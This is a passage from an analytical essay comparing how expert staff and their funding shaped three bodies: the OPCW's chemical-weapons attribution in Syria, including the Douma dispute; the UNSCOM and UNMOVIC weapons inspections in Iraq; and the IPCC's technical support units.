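The OPCW's *Report of the Fourth Special Session* (2018) lists how each country voted. Kazakhstan, Belarus, Venezuela, Iran and Burundi each proposed an amendment to the British draft, and none won more than 23 votes. On 27 June the Conference adopted the draft by 82 votes to 24, with 26 abstentions by Meier's count. India voted against the decision, but it was not simply following Syria's allies, since it had supported none of the five amendments and had voted against Kazakhstan's.

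The Conference normally decides by consensus. When it votes on a matter of substance, it requires a two-thirds majority, not counting abstentions, the same rule it had used to remove Bustani. The 82 votes in favor were 77 percent of the votes cast. If abstentions had counted, the decision would have needed 88 votes and failed by six.

### What the decision allows

Paragraph 10 of the OPCW's decision *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (2018) requires the secretariat to "put in place arrangements to identify the perpetrators" of chemical weapons use in Syria by reporting all information that may bear on the origin of the weapons. The paragraph does not make this depend on Syria's consent or a request from any member. It also sets no end date, whereas the Security Council had to renew the joint mechanism.

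It covers only cases in which the Fact-Finding Mission has already determined that someone used or probably used a chemical weapon, and on which the joint mechanism has not issued a report. The mission is part of the secretariat, so the staff control the first condition. They also interpret the second condition loosely. The OPCW's *Work of the Investigation and Identification Team* (2019) describes the open cases as those on which the mechanism had "not reached a conclusion", which also includes attacks the mechanism had examined but could not attribute to anyone.

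By then the mission had confirmed at least 39 incidents, and the mechanism had attributed responsibility for six of them. The secretariat could choose which of the other 33 to investigate, and it started with nine. Within Syria, it could open investigations on its own initiative, which OPCW staff formally cannot do anywhere else.

Paragraph 19 covers other countries in weaker language. The Conference "affirms" that someone should identify the perpetrators whenever chemical weapons are used on a member's territory, and "underscores the added value" of an independent investigation by the secretariat, but it doesn't instruct anyone to carry one out. Paragraph 20 does contain a modest decision, which lets a state investigating an attack on its own soil ask the Director-General for experts to help identify the attackers.

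When the decision was new, Meier thought that the secretariat might later investigate responsibility for attacks outside Syria. Fernando Arias, the Spanish diplomat who succeeded Üzümcü in July 2018, ruled this out unless the governing bodies authorize it case by case. In the OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General to the Conference of the States Parties* (2025), he called paragraph 19 "a principle" and said that a general power to name perpetrators in any member state had been "out of the question" in 2018.

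Secretariats often read a vague mandate broadly, but this one read its mandate narrowly even though it could have quoted a text that supported a broader reading. Arias may have been right about what the members had meant. He also had good reason not to reopen the argument, because several delegations had just raised it at the same session.

| Body | Created by | Question | What it depended on |
|---|---|---|---|
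| Declaration Assessment Team, from 2014 | Director-General | Is Syria's declaration complete? | Talks with Syria |
| Fact-Finding Mission, from 2014 | Director-General | Did someone use a chemical weapon? | Syria's consent for site visits |
| Joint Investigative Mechanism, 2015–2017 | Security Council | Who used it? | Renewal by a Council in which Russia has a veto |
| Investigation and Identification Team, from 2019 | Director-General, on the Conference's instruction | Who used it? | A budget adopted by the Conference |

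### Whether the members needed to amend the treaty

Russia argued that the Conference had no power to do this. The head of its delegation, Kalamanov (2018), said in *Statement by Mr G.V. Kalamanov* that neither the Conference, the Council nor the secretariat had a mandate to attribute violations, and that only an amendment under Article XV could create one. He added that the decision imposed obligations that states had not accepted when they signed. He also argued that attribution belongs to the Security Council because it is part of the power to take coercive measures against states. Syria's ambassador, Al-Sabbagh (2018), also said in *Statement by H.E. Ambassador Bassam Al-Sabbagh* that the decision had no legal basis.

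This point mattered a great deal because an amendment under Article XV fails if a single member votes against it, so Syria alone could have blocked one.

The majority set out its legal case in the decision's preamble, which relies on powers already in the treaty. Article VIII lets the Conference take decisions on any matter within the treaty's scope and requires it to review compliance. It also requires the secretariat to carry out verification and to inform the Council of any doubts about compliance that the secretariat cannot resolve. The most specific provision, in the treaty's annex on verification, requires inspectors investigating an alleged attack to include in their report any information they find that might help identify the origin of the weapon. Paragraph 10 of the decision borrows this language in its reference to information relevant to "the origin of those chemical weapons".

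However, the party that used a weapon is not always the party it came from. A rebel group might fire a shell that it had stolen from an army depot, and a report on the shell's origin would then implicate the army. Paragraph 10 links the two with the word "by", as though reporting where the weapon came from were enough to identify the perpetrator. The annex also covers investigations that a state has requested, which was not how the Fact-Finding Mission worked.

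Even so, the majority had the better argument about Syria. The team set up under paragraph 10 cannot punish anyone, and it states in its reports that it has no authority to find a state in breach of the treaty. That judgement stays with the OPCW's Executive Council and Conference, so the Security Council has lost none of its powers. Syria acquired no new obligation either, because it had accepted a duty to co-operate with the secretariat when it joined the treaty. Russia had accepted in 2015 that OPCW staff could take part in attribution, though it could fairly reply that the authority then came from the Security Council.

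Kalamanov's warning about precedent is harder to dismiss. The treaty's drafters gave every member a veto over changes to the text. If two thirds of those voting can assign the staff any task that serves the treaty's purpose, that veto protects a state much less than it seems to. No court has ruled on the dispute. The nuclear inspectorate widened its work after Iraq's violations without a contested vote of this kind, so its critics had less to attack at the time.

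In November 2018 the Conference approved a 2019 budget that funded attribution. The treaty's five-yearly review conference, held the same month, ended without an agreed final document. Sanders-Zakre (2018), in *Covering the CWC Conference of States Parties and 4th Review Conference*, called this failure a negative political signal but the funding a notable gain. The June vote probably made agreement harder, as Meier had predicted, but members also disagreed on other matters, including American doubts about Iran's compliance.

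### How the team reaches a finding

The Investigation and Identification Team began work in June 2019 under the Director-General's authority. It has a coordinator, investigators, analysts, a legal adviser and an information specialist. In 2019, its members and the secretariat staff supporting it came from thirteen countries. None of these countries was a permanent member of the Security Council, though six belonged to NATO. The staff must sign a secrecy agreement.

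The team cannot compel anyone to give it evidence. It starts with the Fact-Finding Mission's files, interviews witnesses again, asks governments for information and hires outside specialists who have not worked on the incident before. Samples go first to the OPCW's own laboratory, where staff divide them and add control samples whose contents they know. Two independent laboratories then check the seals and analyse both the samples and the controls. If a laboratory misreads a control, the OPCW knows not to trust its other results.

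The "chain of custody" documents each transfer of an object, but only from the time the secretariat receives it. Inspectors often could not reach a site until long after an attack, so other people collected some of the evidence. This gap in the record is a real weakness. The team tries to make up for it by looking for photographs, video, witnesses and forensic traces that tie the object to the place, and by not basing a conclusion on any single item.

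The standard of proof is "reasonable grounds to believe", which UN commissions of inquiry also use and which is lower than the standard for a criminal conviction. The 2019 note uses "suspect" instead of "believe", which is normally a weaker test than the one in the later reports. In the public versions, the secretariat blacks out the names of individuals, even the former president's. The 2018 decision also requires the secretariat to pass evidence to a UN body that prepares files for criminal trials, so a finding can be useful even if the governing bodies do nothing with it.

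The team's fifth report (OPCW, 2026) shows how an attribution is built. On 1 October 2016, a yellow gas cylinder landed beside a cave system near a hospital in the town of Kafr Zeita, and the team concluded that chlorine from it injured 35 named people. The secretariat received the cylinder more than six months later.

- **The chemical.** Rust on the cylinder's neck contained seven times as much chloride as rust on its body, as one would expect if chlorine had escaped from the top. A compound that forms when chlorine reacts with the paint was 21 times more concentrated there.
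- **The date.** Chlorine strips zinc from brass and leaves it red-brown for a short time, until corrosion covers it. Photographs taken about 15 hours after the attack showed this colour on the valve, so nobody had brought in a cylinder left over from an earlier attack.
- **The fall.** The dents matched an impact at about 120 metres per second. An object dropped from the top of the valley's sides, at most 30 metres up, would reach only about 24. Some 40,000 simulations left three possibilities: a slow helicopter above 800 metres, a fast one above 550, or an aeroplane below 150.
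- **The aircraft.** Twenty witnesses had seen or heard a helicopter. The team checked thirteen airbases within range and ruled out all but Hama, where an army formation called the Tiger Forces controlled several helicopters.

The team could not establish who had given the order.

### The findings and what states did with them

The team has assigned responsibility for seven attacks in five reports. The table's Ltamenah figures come from the first report, as quoted by Al-Bab (2020), a website on Middle Eastern politics, and its Saraqib figure comes from Al-Monitor (2021).

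| Attack | Chemical | People affected | Attributed to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ltamenah, 24 March 2017 | Sarin | At least 16 | Syrian air force |
| Ltamenah, 25 March 2017 | Chlorine, dropped on a hospital | At least 30 | Syrian air force |
| Ltamenah, 30 March 2017 | Sarin | At least 60 | Syrian air force |
| Saraqib, 4 February 2018 | Chlorine | 12 | Syrian air force |
| Douma, 7 April 2018 | Chlorine | 43 killed, dozens more affected | Syrian air force |
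| Marea, 1 September 2015 | Sulfur mustard | Not compared here | Islamic State |
| Kafr Zeita, 1 October 2016 | Chlorine | 35 injured, dozens more affected | Syrian air force |

Syria denied everything and refused the team access. It also did not send the information the team had requested on the Saraqib attack, according to Global Issues' *‘Reasonable grounds’ to believe Syrian military helicopter deployed chemical weapon* (2021).

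In July 2020, after the Ltamenah report, the Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons used in those attacks and the places where it had made them. Syria did not comply, and in April 2021 the Conference suspended its rights to vote and hold office, by 87 votes to 15 with 34 abstentions. It was the first time the OPCW had punished a member this way. The secretariat's findings clearly influenced other states' decisions, but there is little sign that they influenced the Syrian government, which went on denying that it had any chemical weapons left.

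### The dispute over Douma

The Douma attack came during a government offensive to recapture the town from rebels. A week later the United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian targets without waiting for inspectors. The Fact-Finding Mission reached the site two weeks after the attack. In March 2019 it reported reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, as a weapon.

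Two OPCW inspectors disagreed, and their objections leaked during 2019. Ian Henderson, an engineer, had studied the two gas cylinders found in the buildings. He compared the damage to the cylinders and the roofs with what a fall from an aircraft should cause, and thought it more likely that someone had placed both cylinders by hand, which would have meant the attack was staged.

The other inspector had complained in an internal email in June 2018 that edits to a draft report misrepresented the evidence. He pointed out that the samples contained only traces of chlorinated compounds, which could have come from ordinary products such as household bleach. He also objected that the edits had removed a discussion of how poorly the victims' symptoms fitted chlorine.

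Arias ordered an inquiry into the leaks. In February 2020 the investigators reported that both men had broken their duty of confidentiality. They said Henderson had not belonged to the Fact-Finding Mission and had written his assessment without all its material. They also said the other inspector had left before the mission did most of its analysis. Henderson disputed their description of his role. Arias stood by the mission's conclusion.

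These findings explain why the secretariat gave the two men's views less weight, but they don't answer the objections, because whether Henderson's calculations were right doesn't depend on which team he belonged to.

For its report (OPCW, 2023), the attribution team's staff and outside experts dropped test cylinders, modelled how gas would spread through the building, and considered data on 70 samples and 66 witness statements. They examined whether someone could have staged the scene and whether the cylinders could have arrived in some other way. The team concluded that a helicopter had dropped both cylinders. One burst on a roof and quickly filled the building below with chlorine, killing 43 people. The other broke through the roof of an empty building and leaked slowly. The team followed up alternative explanations from Syria and other states but found nothing concrete to support them.

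This is much stronger than what either dissenter had offered, because the team tested the rival explanations against chemical, medical and physical evidence together. But it did not end the dispute. Syria had refused the team access to the site, so the team relied on material others had gathered there. The team's mandate also took the Fact-Finding Mission's conclusion as its starting point, which was awkward because that conclusion was itself in dispute. And the same secretariat employed the original investigators, commissioned the inquiry and produced the later report. Bustani and others asked the OPCW to let all the inspectors who had worked on Douma present their views in a suitable forum, but it never held such a meeting. Outsiders can read the team's reasoning but cannot check most of the confidential files behind it.

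Douma mostly shows that the leaks had little effect on the secretariat's technical authority. Russia had rejected the secretariat's right to attribute attacks before either document came out, so the dissenters gave it better arguments for a position it already held. The Conference suspended Syria in 2021, well over a year after the leaks became public. The majority was slightly larger than in 2018, and the number of states voting against fell from 24 to 15. However, the 2021 vote was based on other attacks, and eight more states abstained than in 2018, so it is only indirect evidence that the secretariat had kept its credibility.

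An inspectorate that expects such disputes could prepare better by publishing dissenting technical opinions with its reports, or by having outside scientists review the analysis before any leak. Either step would give governments a minority view to quote, but in this case they got one from leaks anyway.

### After the fall of Assad

Bashar al-Assad fled Syria on 8 December 2024. Two months later Arias met the new president in Damascus, with a member of the attribution team in his delegation, and the president promised full access. The team's staff returned in June and September 2025. On the second visit, officials gave them documents about the Kafr Zeita attack, the first time Syria had co-operated with one of the team's investigations.

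Security and logistical problems still kept the staff from reaching Kafr Zeita itself before they finished their report. Their experts thought a visit nine years after the attack would have added little.

The clearest new evidence concerns Syria's declaration. In May 2026 the secretariat, with the government's help, found a large quantity of undeclared chemical weapons, including 42 aerial bombs. It verified their destruction in August, according to *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (Ibrahim, 2026), a Syrian state news agency report on a speech by Sabrina Dallafior, the current Director-General. Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026) also reported that inspectors had confirmed the destruction, the first in Syria since 2014. In early November a secretariat team identified what it believes is equipment for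 making or using chemical weapons.

The Declaration Assessment Team was therefore right to doubt that Syria had declared everything. The 2018 decision had reached the same conclusion, on the grounds that a state that used sarin in 2017 could not have given up all its weapons in 2014. Undeclared bombs make the attributions more plausible, but they do not show who attacked a particular town.

No published evidence since December 2024 has overturned any of the team's findings, but this is limited support for the older ones because the team has not publicly reinvestigated those cases. The Kafr Zeita report cited the team's conclusions on Ltamenah, Saraqib and Douma as part of a pattern but did not test them again. The evidence for the Kafr Zeita finding is sufficient without them. Syrian flight records or testimony from air force officers could do more to settle the argument over Douma than another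 study of the cylinders.

The new government's acceptance of the findings is not strong evidence for them either, because the findings incriminate its enemies and it has gained from co-operating. In July 2026 the OPCW restored Syria's voting rights, citing a "significant change in circumstances" (Euronews, *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights*, 2026). By October Syria was taking part in a French-founded partnership against impunity for chemical attacks (Deeb, *Syria chemical weapons partnership could strengthen accountability, center says*, 2026).

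Three of the nine attacks on the team's original list, all three from April 2014, still had no published attribution after the fifth report. The Syrian government no longer obstructs those investigations, but unpaid American dues for 2026 might hinder them.

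## The UN inspectors in Iraq: who employs and pays the experts

Unlike the OPCW's investigators in Syria, who worked for the organisation that published their findings, most of the UN's weapons inspectors in Iraq during the 1990s were on loan from governments that kept paying them. They belonged to the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), which the Security Council set up in 1991 and replaced in December 1999 with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). Both were temporary bodies of the Security Council, not treaty secretariats, and they had nearly the same task in the same country. But UNMOVIC hired its own staff and had steady funding from the start, so comparing the two gives some idea of whether it matters who employs and pays inspectors.

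The inspectors' task came from resolution 687, which Iraq accepted as part of the ceasefire after the 1991 Gulf War. The resolution required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and all missiles with a range above 150 kilometres. The IAEA dealt with the nuclear programme, and its earlier failure to notice that programme led to the reforms described above. The Council tied relief from its main sanctions to Iraq's disarmament, so every government with a view on the sanctions had an interest in what the inspectors reported.

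### Staff, money and access

UNSCOM had "relied mainly on staff seconded from and paid by national Governments", according to the organisational plan for UNMOVIC (United Nations, 2000). The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1284* (1999) required UNMOVIC's staff to be international civil servants, bound by the UN Charter's ban on taking instructions from governments. UNMOVIC could still accept experts free of charge, but only in special circumstances and with its head's express approval. UNMOVIC's review of both inspection efforts, *Observations and Lessons Learned*, reports that UNMOVIC accepted very few such experts, among them medical and communications staff.

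| | UNSCOM | UNMOVIC |
|---|---|---|
| Employer of the inspectors | Mostly the governments that lent them | The UN, on fixed-term or short-term contracts |
| Source of money | Gifts from governments and frozen Iraqi assets; from 1996, 0.8% of Iraq's UN-supervised oil sales | A small share of the same oil sales |
| Choice of head | The UN Secretary-General appointed Rolf Ekeus of Sweden, then Richard Butler of Australia | The Secretary-General appointed Hans Blix of Sweden, subject to the Council's approval |
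| Access on paper | Anywhere, at any time | The same |
| Satellite pictures | Governments supplied and interpreted nearly all of them | UNMOVIC bought its own and also accepted some from governments |
| Intelligence from governments | Close co-operation with a few governments | One office received it, and nothing was to flow back |

The change of employer also affected what governments knew about the staff. A government that lends inspectors and pays their salaries knows who they are. In October 2002, when a British member of parliament asked how many Britons worked for UNMOVIC, the minister, Mike O'Brien, replied that there were seven "as far as we are aware", and that UNMOVIC did not have to tell the government whom it hired (Hansard 2002).

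UNSCOM's funding clearly differed from that of its successor, UNMOVIC, only until 1996. UNSCOM began without an approved budget, and its head spent much of his time asking governments for money. They gave it vehicles, six helicopters with crews and an American U-2 spy plane. In 1996 Iraq agreed to sell oil under UN supervision, and UNSCOM began to receive 0.8 percent of the proceeds. UNMOVIC's *Basic facts* (2002) confirms that UNMOVIC was also funded by a small portion of the oil money.

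UNSCOM and UNMOVIC had almost the same access rights. Resolution 1284 granted UNMOVIC "immediate, unconditional and unrestricted access" to sites, records and officials, and passed on all of UNSCOM's existing rights. On paper, both bodies had far more access than the IAEA has under an ordinary safeguards agreement. Iraq had still found ways to resist UNSCOM. The mandate referred to respect for Iraq's sovereignty, and Iraq used this to contest visits to presidential palaces and other "sensitive" sites.

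### What UNSCOM found and destroyed

UNSCOM had a team in Iraq within two months. In March 1999, after its inspections had ended, a panel under the Brazilian ambassador Celso Amorim reviewed the results. Amorim (1999), in *Letter dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the Panels*, listed what UNSCOM had destroyed, seen destroyed or otherwise accounted for:

- **Missiles.** 817 of the 819 banned missiles that Iraq had imported ready for use.
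- **Chemical weapons.** More than 88,000 munitions, over 600 tonnes of chemical agents and some 4,000 tonnes of ingredients.
- **Biological weapons.** Al Hakam, the main declared factory, and about 22 tonnes of material for growing microbes.

The inspectors often had to reconstruct what had happened, because Iraq had secretly destroyed some of its weapons and the documents about them. To check Iraq's account of its home-made missiles, for example, they estimated how much the engine parts should have weighed and found that this roughly matched the weight of the metal ingots and scrap that Iraq showed them.

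Iraq had declared no biological weapons programme. Inspectors collected enough evidence to make it admit to parts of one, and in 1995 Hussein Kamel, the head of its military industries and Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, defected to Jordan. Recognising such a programme takes people with hands-on weapons experience, and the UN has as much trouble finding them as the OPCW does. According to UNMOVIC, many governments lent UNSCOM their best specialists in the early years but sent less experienced people later.

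The panel concluded that "the bulk of Iraq's proscribed weapons programmes has been eliminated". Fourteen of its twenty members came from UNSCOM or the IAEA, so they were partly judging their own work. The panel also listed what remained unexplained, including 550 shells filled with mustard agent that Iraq said it had lost and about 500 bombs it had not accounted for.

### How intelligence services used the inspections

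In January 1999 the Washington Post and the Boston Globe reported that the United States had used UNSCOM's work to gather information on Saddam Hussein's security services, and that this information had helped it choose targets for air strikes the month before. Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* reports that the US government then confirmed installing equipment in Iraq, at UNSCOM's request, to intercept the security services' coded radio messages. It also confirmed that it gave Butler and his American deputy, Charles Duelfer, the material relevant to disarmament and kept other material for itself. US officials argued that Iraq was to blame, because the same units guarded both the weapons and the regime.

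The Post published a second, more damaging report on 2 March, which Springer summarises in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*. In 1996 American technicians installed a system that sent pictures from UNSCOM's cameras at Iraqi sites to its Baghdad headquarters. The Post's unnamed official sources said that the technicians had hidden antennas in the system to pick up Iraqi military communications unrelated to banned weapons. Butler, Ekeus and the UN Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, all denied knowing of any such operation.

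CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?* quoted a White House spokesman who acknowledged that the United States had gathered intelligence but would not comment on whether it had hidden this from UNSCOM. He said everything the United States did was meant to help UNSCOM. The evidence for the January story is stronger because the government admitted the main facts, while the March story depends on anonymous sources.

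Butler had insisted in January that his staff were not spies, according to RFE/RL's *Iraq* (1999). He may well have been right about them, but the arrangement Washington admitted to was still bad. UNSCOM needed to know how Iraq was hiding its weapons but could not intercept radio messages itself. The United States ran the equipment that could, so it could decide what to share and what else to collect.

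The 1996 date also suggests that steady funding was not enough to prevent the operation. UNSCOM began receiving oil revenue that year, and the operation reportedly ran for three years. By then UNSCOM could pay for some of what it had borrowed, but it still relied on foreign technicians for sensitive equipment. Hiring the inspectors directly would not have stopped those technicians either. UNSCOM would have needed to own and run the equipment, or at least have people who could inspect it.

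### How UNSCOM lost the Council's support

Findlay attributes UNSCOM's end to its perceived closeness to Western intelligence agencies, but this was probably only part of the cause. Iraq banned inspections in August 1998, five months before the first newspaper reports of such ties, although people were already accusing the United States of interfering in UNSCOM's work. The permanent members of the Security Council also disagreed about sanctions. Russia, France and China wanted to lift them and use monitoring to keep Iraq from rearming, while the United States and Britain insisted on complete disarmament first.

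On 16 December 1998 the inspectors left, and the United States and Britain began three days of bombing. *The Case for Iraq's Qualitative Disarmament*, in Arms Control Today, recounts that the two governments justified the bombing with an UNSCOM report on Iraq's lack of co-operation, which the Council had not yet had a chance to discuss. UNSCOM had little control over how they used its report, but many in the Council now connected its inspections with the bombing.

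Butler resigned in June 1999. In an interview the following month, published as *The Lessons and Legacy of UNSCOM* (Scoblic 1999), he said UNSCOM had lost only the Council's political support and was still the best tool for the job. He also thought Iraq and its friends had exploited the intelligence issue. That is plausible, but they could exploit it so well because much of what they alleged was true. The issue let governments oppose UNSCOM without having to show that Iraq had disarmed.

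Amorim's panel had recommended using UN employees as inspectors wherever possible, and the Council accepted the advice when it created UNMOVIC. The vote was 11 to 0, with Russia, China, France and Malaysia abstaining (United Nations, 1999). Independent staff were therefore not enough to win the support of three permanent members, though none vetoed UNMOVIC.

### UNMOVIC's sixteen weeks in Iraq

Iraq did not let the inspectors back in until November 2002. Blix had used the delay to give each of them several weeks of training. UNSCOM had trained its chief inspectors for three days and the others not at all. UNMOVIC kept a small core staff in New York and a roster of trained specialists from more than 50 countries, who received short UN contracts when it called them up. About a third of UNSCOM's experienced staff moved to UNMOVIC.

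Between 27 November 2002 and 18 March 2003, UNMOVIC carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites, including 88 that inspectors had never visited. They followed up tips from governments about underground factories and mobile laboratories, but found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons. Their most important find was the Al Samoud 2, a missile that could fly more than 150 kilometres. Iraq destroyed about 70 of these missiles under UN supervision.

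UNMOVIC told the Council what it had looked for and which questions were still open, but did not say that Iraq had no banned weapons. Pomper and Kerr noted in *Verifying Arms Control Agreements* in June 2003 that American search teams had also found no such weapons after the invasion. In 2004 the American-led Iraq Survey Group, by then under the same Charles Duelfer, concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991. The group had found only a small number of old, abandoned munitions.

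These searches also largely vindicated UNSCOM, which had destroyed far more than UNMOVIC found. Jonathan Tucker, a former UNSCOM inspector, told RFE/RL that the record of both bodies was "looking pretty good". But the searches did not support everything UNSCOM's leaders believed. Butler told Scoblic that Saddam Hussein refused "to stop making or secretly acquiring" weapons of mass destruction, and that anyone who called Iraq disarmed was calling black white. Iraq was still working on banned missiles, as Butler believed, but his other claims were wrong.

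His mistake was understandable after years of Iraqi deception. Iraq had destroyed weapons without witnesses, and the paperwork too, so it could not prove what it had done. Inspectors increasingly put the burden of proof on Iraq. Amorim's panel was more careful, writing that some uncertainty is inevitable when inspectors try to prove that easily hidden objects do not exist, and that how much to accept is a policy judgement. The 550 missing shells were a gap in Iraq's accounts, which is weak evidence that Iraq still had them in usable condition.

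### Borrowed specialists or direct employees

Borrowing staff was quick and gave UNSCOM skills that the UN did not have. Findlay accepts that recruiting people who knew intelligence methods made operational sense in a country that hid its weapons. But this also let Iraq present the inspections as espionage, and for a time it barred American inspectors. Borrowed staff also came and went, so new inspectors often had to learn about a site that someone else had already visited.

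Direct employment had drawbacks too. UNMOVIC had so few experienced people that its field teams and report writers competed for them. Its rule that intelligence should flow only one way protected its independence, but UNMOVIC said the rule may have discouraged governments from sharing information. The Washington Institute reported that some Council members were pressing Blix to keep out experienced arms control specialists in order to placate Iraq. A rule that staff must come from many countries can provide a respectable excuse for excluding such specialists. Jayantha Dhanapala, the UN's head of disarmament, said at a briefing published by the United Nations (2000) that the choice of staff was Blix's prerogative, which gave Blix some protection.

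A UN contract changes a specialist's legal duties more than their career. Someone on the roster who spent a few weeks in Iraq might then return to a government laboratory, just as a seconded inspector would. UNMOVIC still depended on governments for some technical support. It used an American U-2 and a French Mirage for aerial photographs, and a member state helped provide its encryption. Its staff knew that some countries could probably read their messages, and they gave priority to keeping Iraq from doing so.

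UNMOVIC's own review favours direct employment. It was comparing itself with its predecessor, so this is no surprise, and several other differences could explain why it had no scandal like UNSCOM's:

- UNMOVIC worked in Iraq for sixteen weeks and UNSCOM for more than seven years, which gave intelligence services more time to exploit UNSCOM and journalists more time to find out.
- American forces were gathering in the Gulf in late 2002, so Iraq had a strong reason to let the inspectors in.
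- Iraq had far less left to hide, largely because of UNSCOM. UNMOVIC also inherited its archives, and nearly four fifths of the sites it visited were ones that inspectors already knew.
- Butler thought he might have told the Council the truth "too plainly", while Blix was used to working with divided governments from his years at the IAEA.
- By 2003 anyone could buy satellite pictures sharp enough to show objects 60 centimetres across. UNSCOM had no such option for most of its life.

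The comparison therefore cannot show that UN contracts made UNMOVIC more accurate, since UNSCOM's borrowed staff did most of the disarming and got most of the physical facts right. It better supports a narrower claim about credibility. When a government pays the inspectors and runs their equipment, other states have good reason to suspect that it also collects information for itself, and in UNSCOM's case it did. The best compromise seems to be a small permanent staff with its own equipment and a roster of trained experts, provided the permanent staff is large enough to run inspections and write reports at the same time.

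### Accurate findings and the decision to invade

UNMOVIC's inspectors left Iraq on 18 March 2003, and the American-led invasion began two days later. Their findings did not change the decision in Washington, but may have had some influence in the Security Council, where the United States, Britain and Spain had just dropped a draft resolution authorising force for lack of support.

Part of the reason is that a failure to find weapons is less persuasive than a positive finding. In North Korea, the IAEA could show the Board samples that contradicted the government's story. In Iraq, the inspectors could only report one site after another where they had found nothing. *After Non-Detection, What?*, published after the invasion by the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, says that many people had long regarded Iraq as proof that even very intrusive inspections could not stop a determined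 cheat. Anyone who believed this could take an empty site as a sign that Iraq was good at hiding things. UNMOVIC thought that more time would have allowed greater confidence in its results, but it would not have answered that argument.

UNMOVIC had been right, but that did not secure its future either. A year after the withdrawal, *Preserving UNMOVIC* (Findlay, 2004) described it as "in limbo", training inspectors and trying to watch Iraq from a distance. Several Council members reportedly wanted to turn it into a permanent agency for biological weapons and missiles. But its money came from Iraqi oil, and a permanent agency would have needed another source. The Council closed UNMOVIC in June 2007.

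## The staff behind the UN climate science panel

Individual governments pay most of the staff who help the scientists of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) write their reports. The UN's first weapons inspectors in Iraq had a similar arrangement, as they mostly worked for the governments that lent them. Two UN bodies, the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the UN Environment Programme, set up the IPCC in 1988. Its volunteer scientists assess what others have published about climate change, and governments then approve a summary of the findings. In February 2025 the United States cut off a support office it was paying for, which tested how far the IPCC depends on the governments that host such offices.

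### Five units with different employers

*Analysing the IPCC as Actors, Activities and Forms of Authority* (Hughes, 2024) divides the organisation into five units. The staff figures below are for 2026 where the IPCC has published them.

| Unit | Members | Who pays them | Part in a report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel | Delegates of 195 governments | Their governments, with travel money for poorer countries | Approves the budget, outline and summary |
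| Bureau | 34 scientists whom the panel elects | Mostly their usual employers | Chooses the authors and oversees the work |
| Technical support units | 5 to 15 staff for each working group | Mainly the government of one co-chair | Run the writing and review from day to day |
| Secretariat | 17 staff in Geneva | The IPCC's trust fund and UN bodies | Organises meetings, money and communications |
| Authors | 222 people for one working group's report, including review editors | Their usual employers; the IPCC pays no fee | Assess the research and write the chapters |

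The IPCC's secretariat is its only permanent unit and is separate from the UN climate convention's secretariat. The IPCC's bureau includes its chair and the leaders of three working groups. Working Group I covers the physical science, Working Group II the impacts of climate change, and Working Group III ways to limit it.

Two co-chairs lead each working group, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. The developed-country co-chair's government normally pays for the group's support unit, which is usually based in or near that co-chair's institution. A new unit forms for each assessment, and nearly all its staff are new. By Hughes's list of hosts, Britain and the United States ran ten of the eighteen units over the first six assessments.

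Governments also decide who leads the scientists. In 2002, the year the OPCW's members dismissed José Bustani, the panel declined to re-elect its chair, Robert Watson, in its first vote on the post. The United States opposed Watson, which is one common explanation for the result. Another is that members wanted a chair from a developing country, and his successor, Rajendra Pachauri, was Indian. Because Watson's term had ended, governments did not have to give a reason or hold a hearing.

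### One report from outline to summary

Support unit staff were already working on the seventh assessment before Working Group III's report had an outline. By June 2024, the heads of the support units had prepared a detailed schedule for the whole assessment, according to the IPCC's *Report by WGIII* (2024). The schedule had to fit the three main reports around several smaller ones, review periods and holidays.

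In December 2024 about 230 experts met in Kuala Lumpur to draft the outlines. The co-chairs of Working Group III wrote up the result in a background document, consulting their bureau colleagues, and sent it back to the experts to check, according to the IPCC's *Report by the Working Group III* (2025). Governments then agreed on a 15-chapter outline at a meeting in Hangzhou, China, from late February into March 2025.

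The IPCC's *Report by Working Group III* (2025) gives the dates for the next step, choosing authors. Nominations closed on 17 April with 1,211 names. By 21 April the support unit had compiled them, produced statistics and sorted the nominees by expertise, using keywords that the bureau members had agreed. The bureau members spent more than five weeks ranking the candidates independently, then settled the chapter teams at two online meetings and a three-day session in Geneva. The staff did not choose anyone, but the way they matched nominees to keywords could affect who got a close look, because no bureau member could easily study 1,211 people from scratch.

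The authors first met in Paris in December 2025. Most chapters have two coordinating authors, two review editors and between 10 and 21 other authors, who all have other jobs. The support unit's staff introduce them to the rules, remain their main contact, press them to meet deadlines and edit the chapters so that the report reads consistently. The units increasingly supply software too. Working Group II's unit built a portal where its authors draft together, according to the IPCC's *Progress Report WGII* (2026). Working Group I's unit was hiring an officer to develop AI tools for authors, according to the IPCC's *Report by the Working Group I* (2026).

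Working Group III's authors delivered their first rough drafts on time in early 2026. A special report on cities is further along. More than 4,500 experts registered to comment on its first full draft, and they sent over 30,000 comments. Support staff manage the review, while the authors decide how to revise the text. Governments as well as experts were due to review the second draft from May to July 2026.

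At the end, governments accept the chapters of the full report as a whole, without negotiating the wording. The support unit prepares a much shorter summary for policymakers, which delegates go through line by line with the authors present. A co-chair runs the session, and a sentence stays in only if no government in the room holds out against it. The authors can resist changes that would contradict the chapters.

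### How much authority the support staff have

Hughes argues that earlier researchers concentrated on the relationship between science and politics and barely noticed the support units. She had missed them too. In July 2010 she interviewed a former member of Working Group I's unit who had scheduled the work, run meetings and supported the chair. The woman was also an author of the technical summary and had been "making sure the science is ok". Hughes felt afterwards that she did not know what she was studying. She went on to conduct 41 interviews by 2019, and watched governments approve two summaries in 2022.

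In her view, the units have authority because everyone else needs what their staff know. The staff are the only people who work full time on the report, and they see every chapter as it develops. Authors, bureau members, delegates and even the secretariat go to them to find out what is happening. The head of a unit is often an established scientist with IPCC experience, which helps win the authors' respect.

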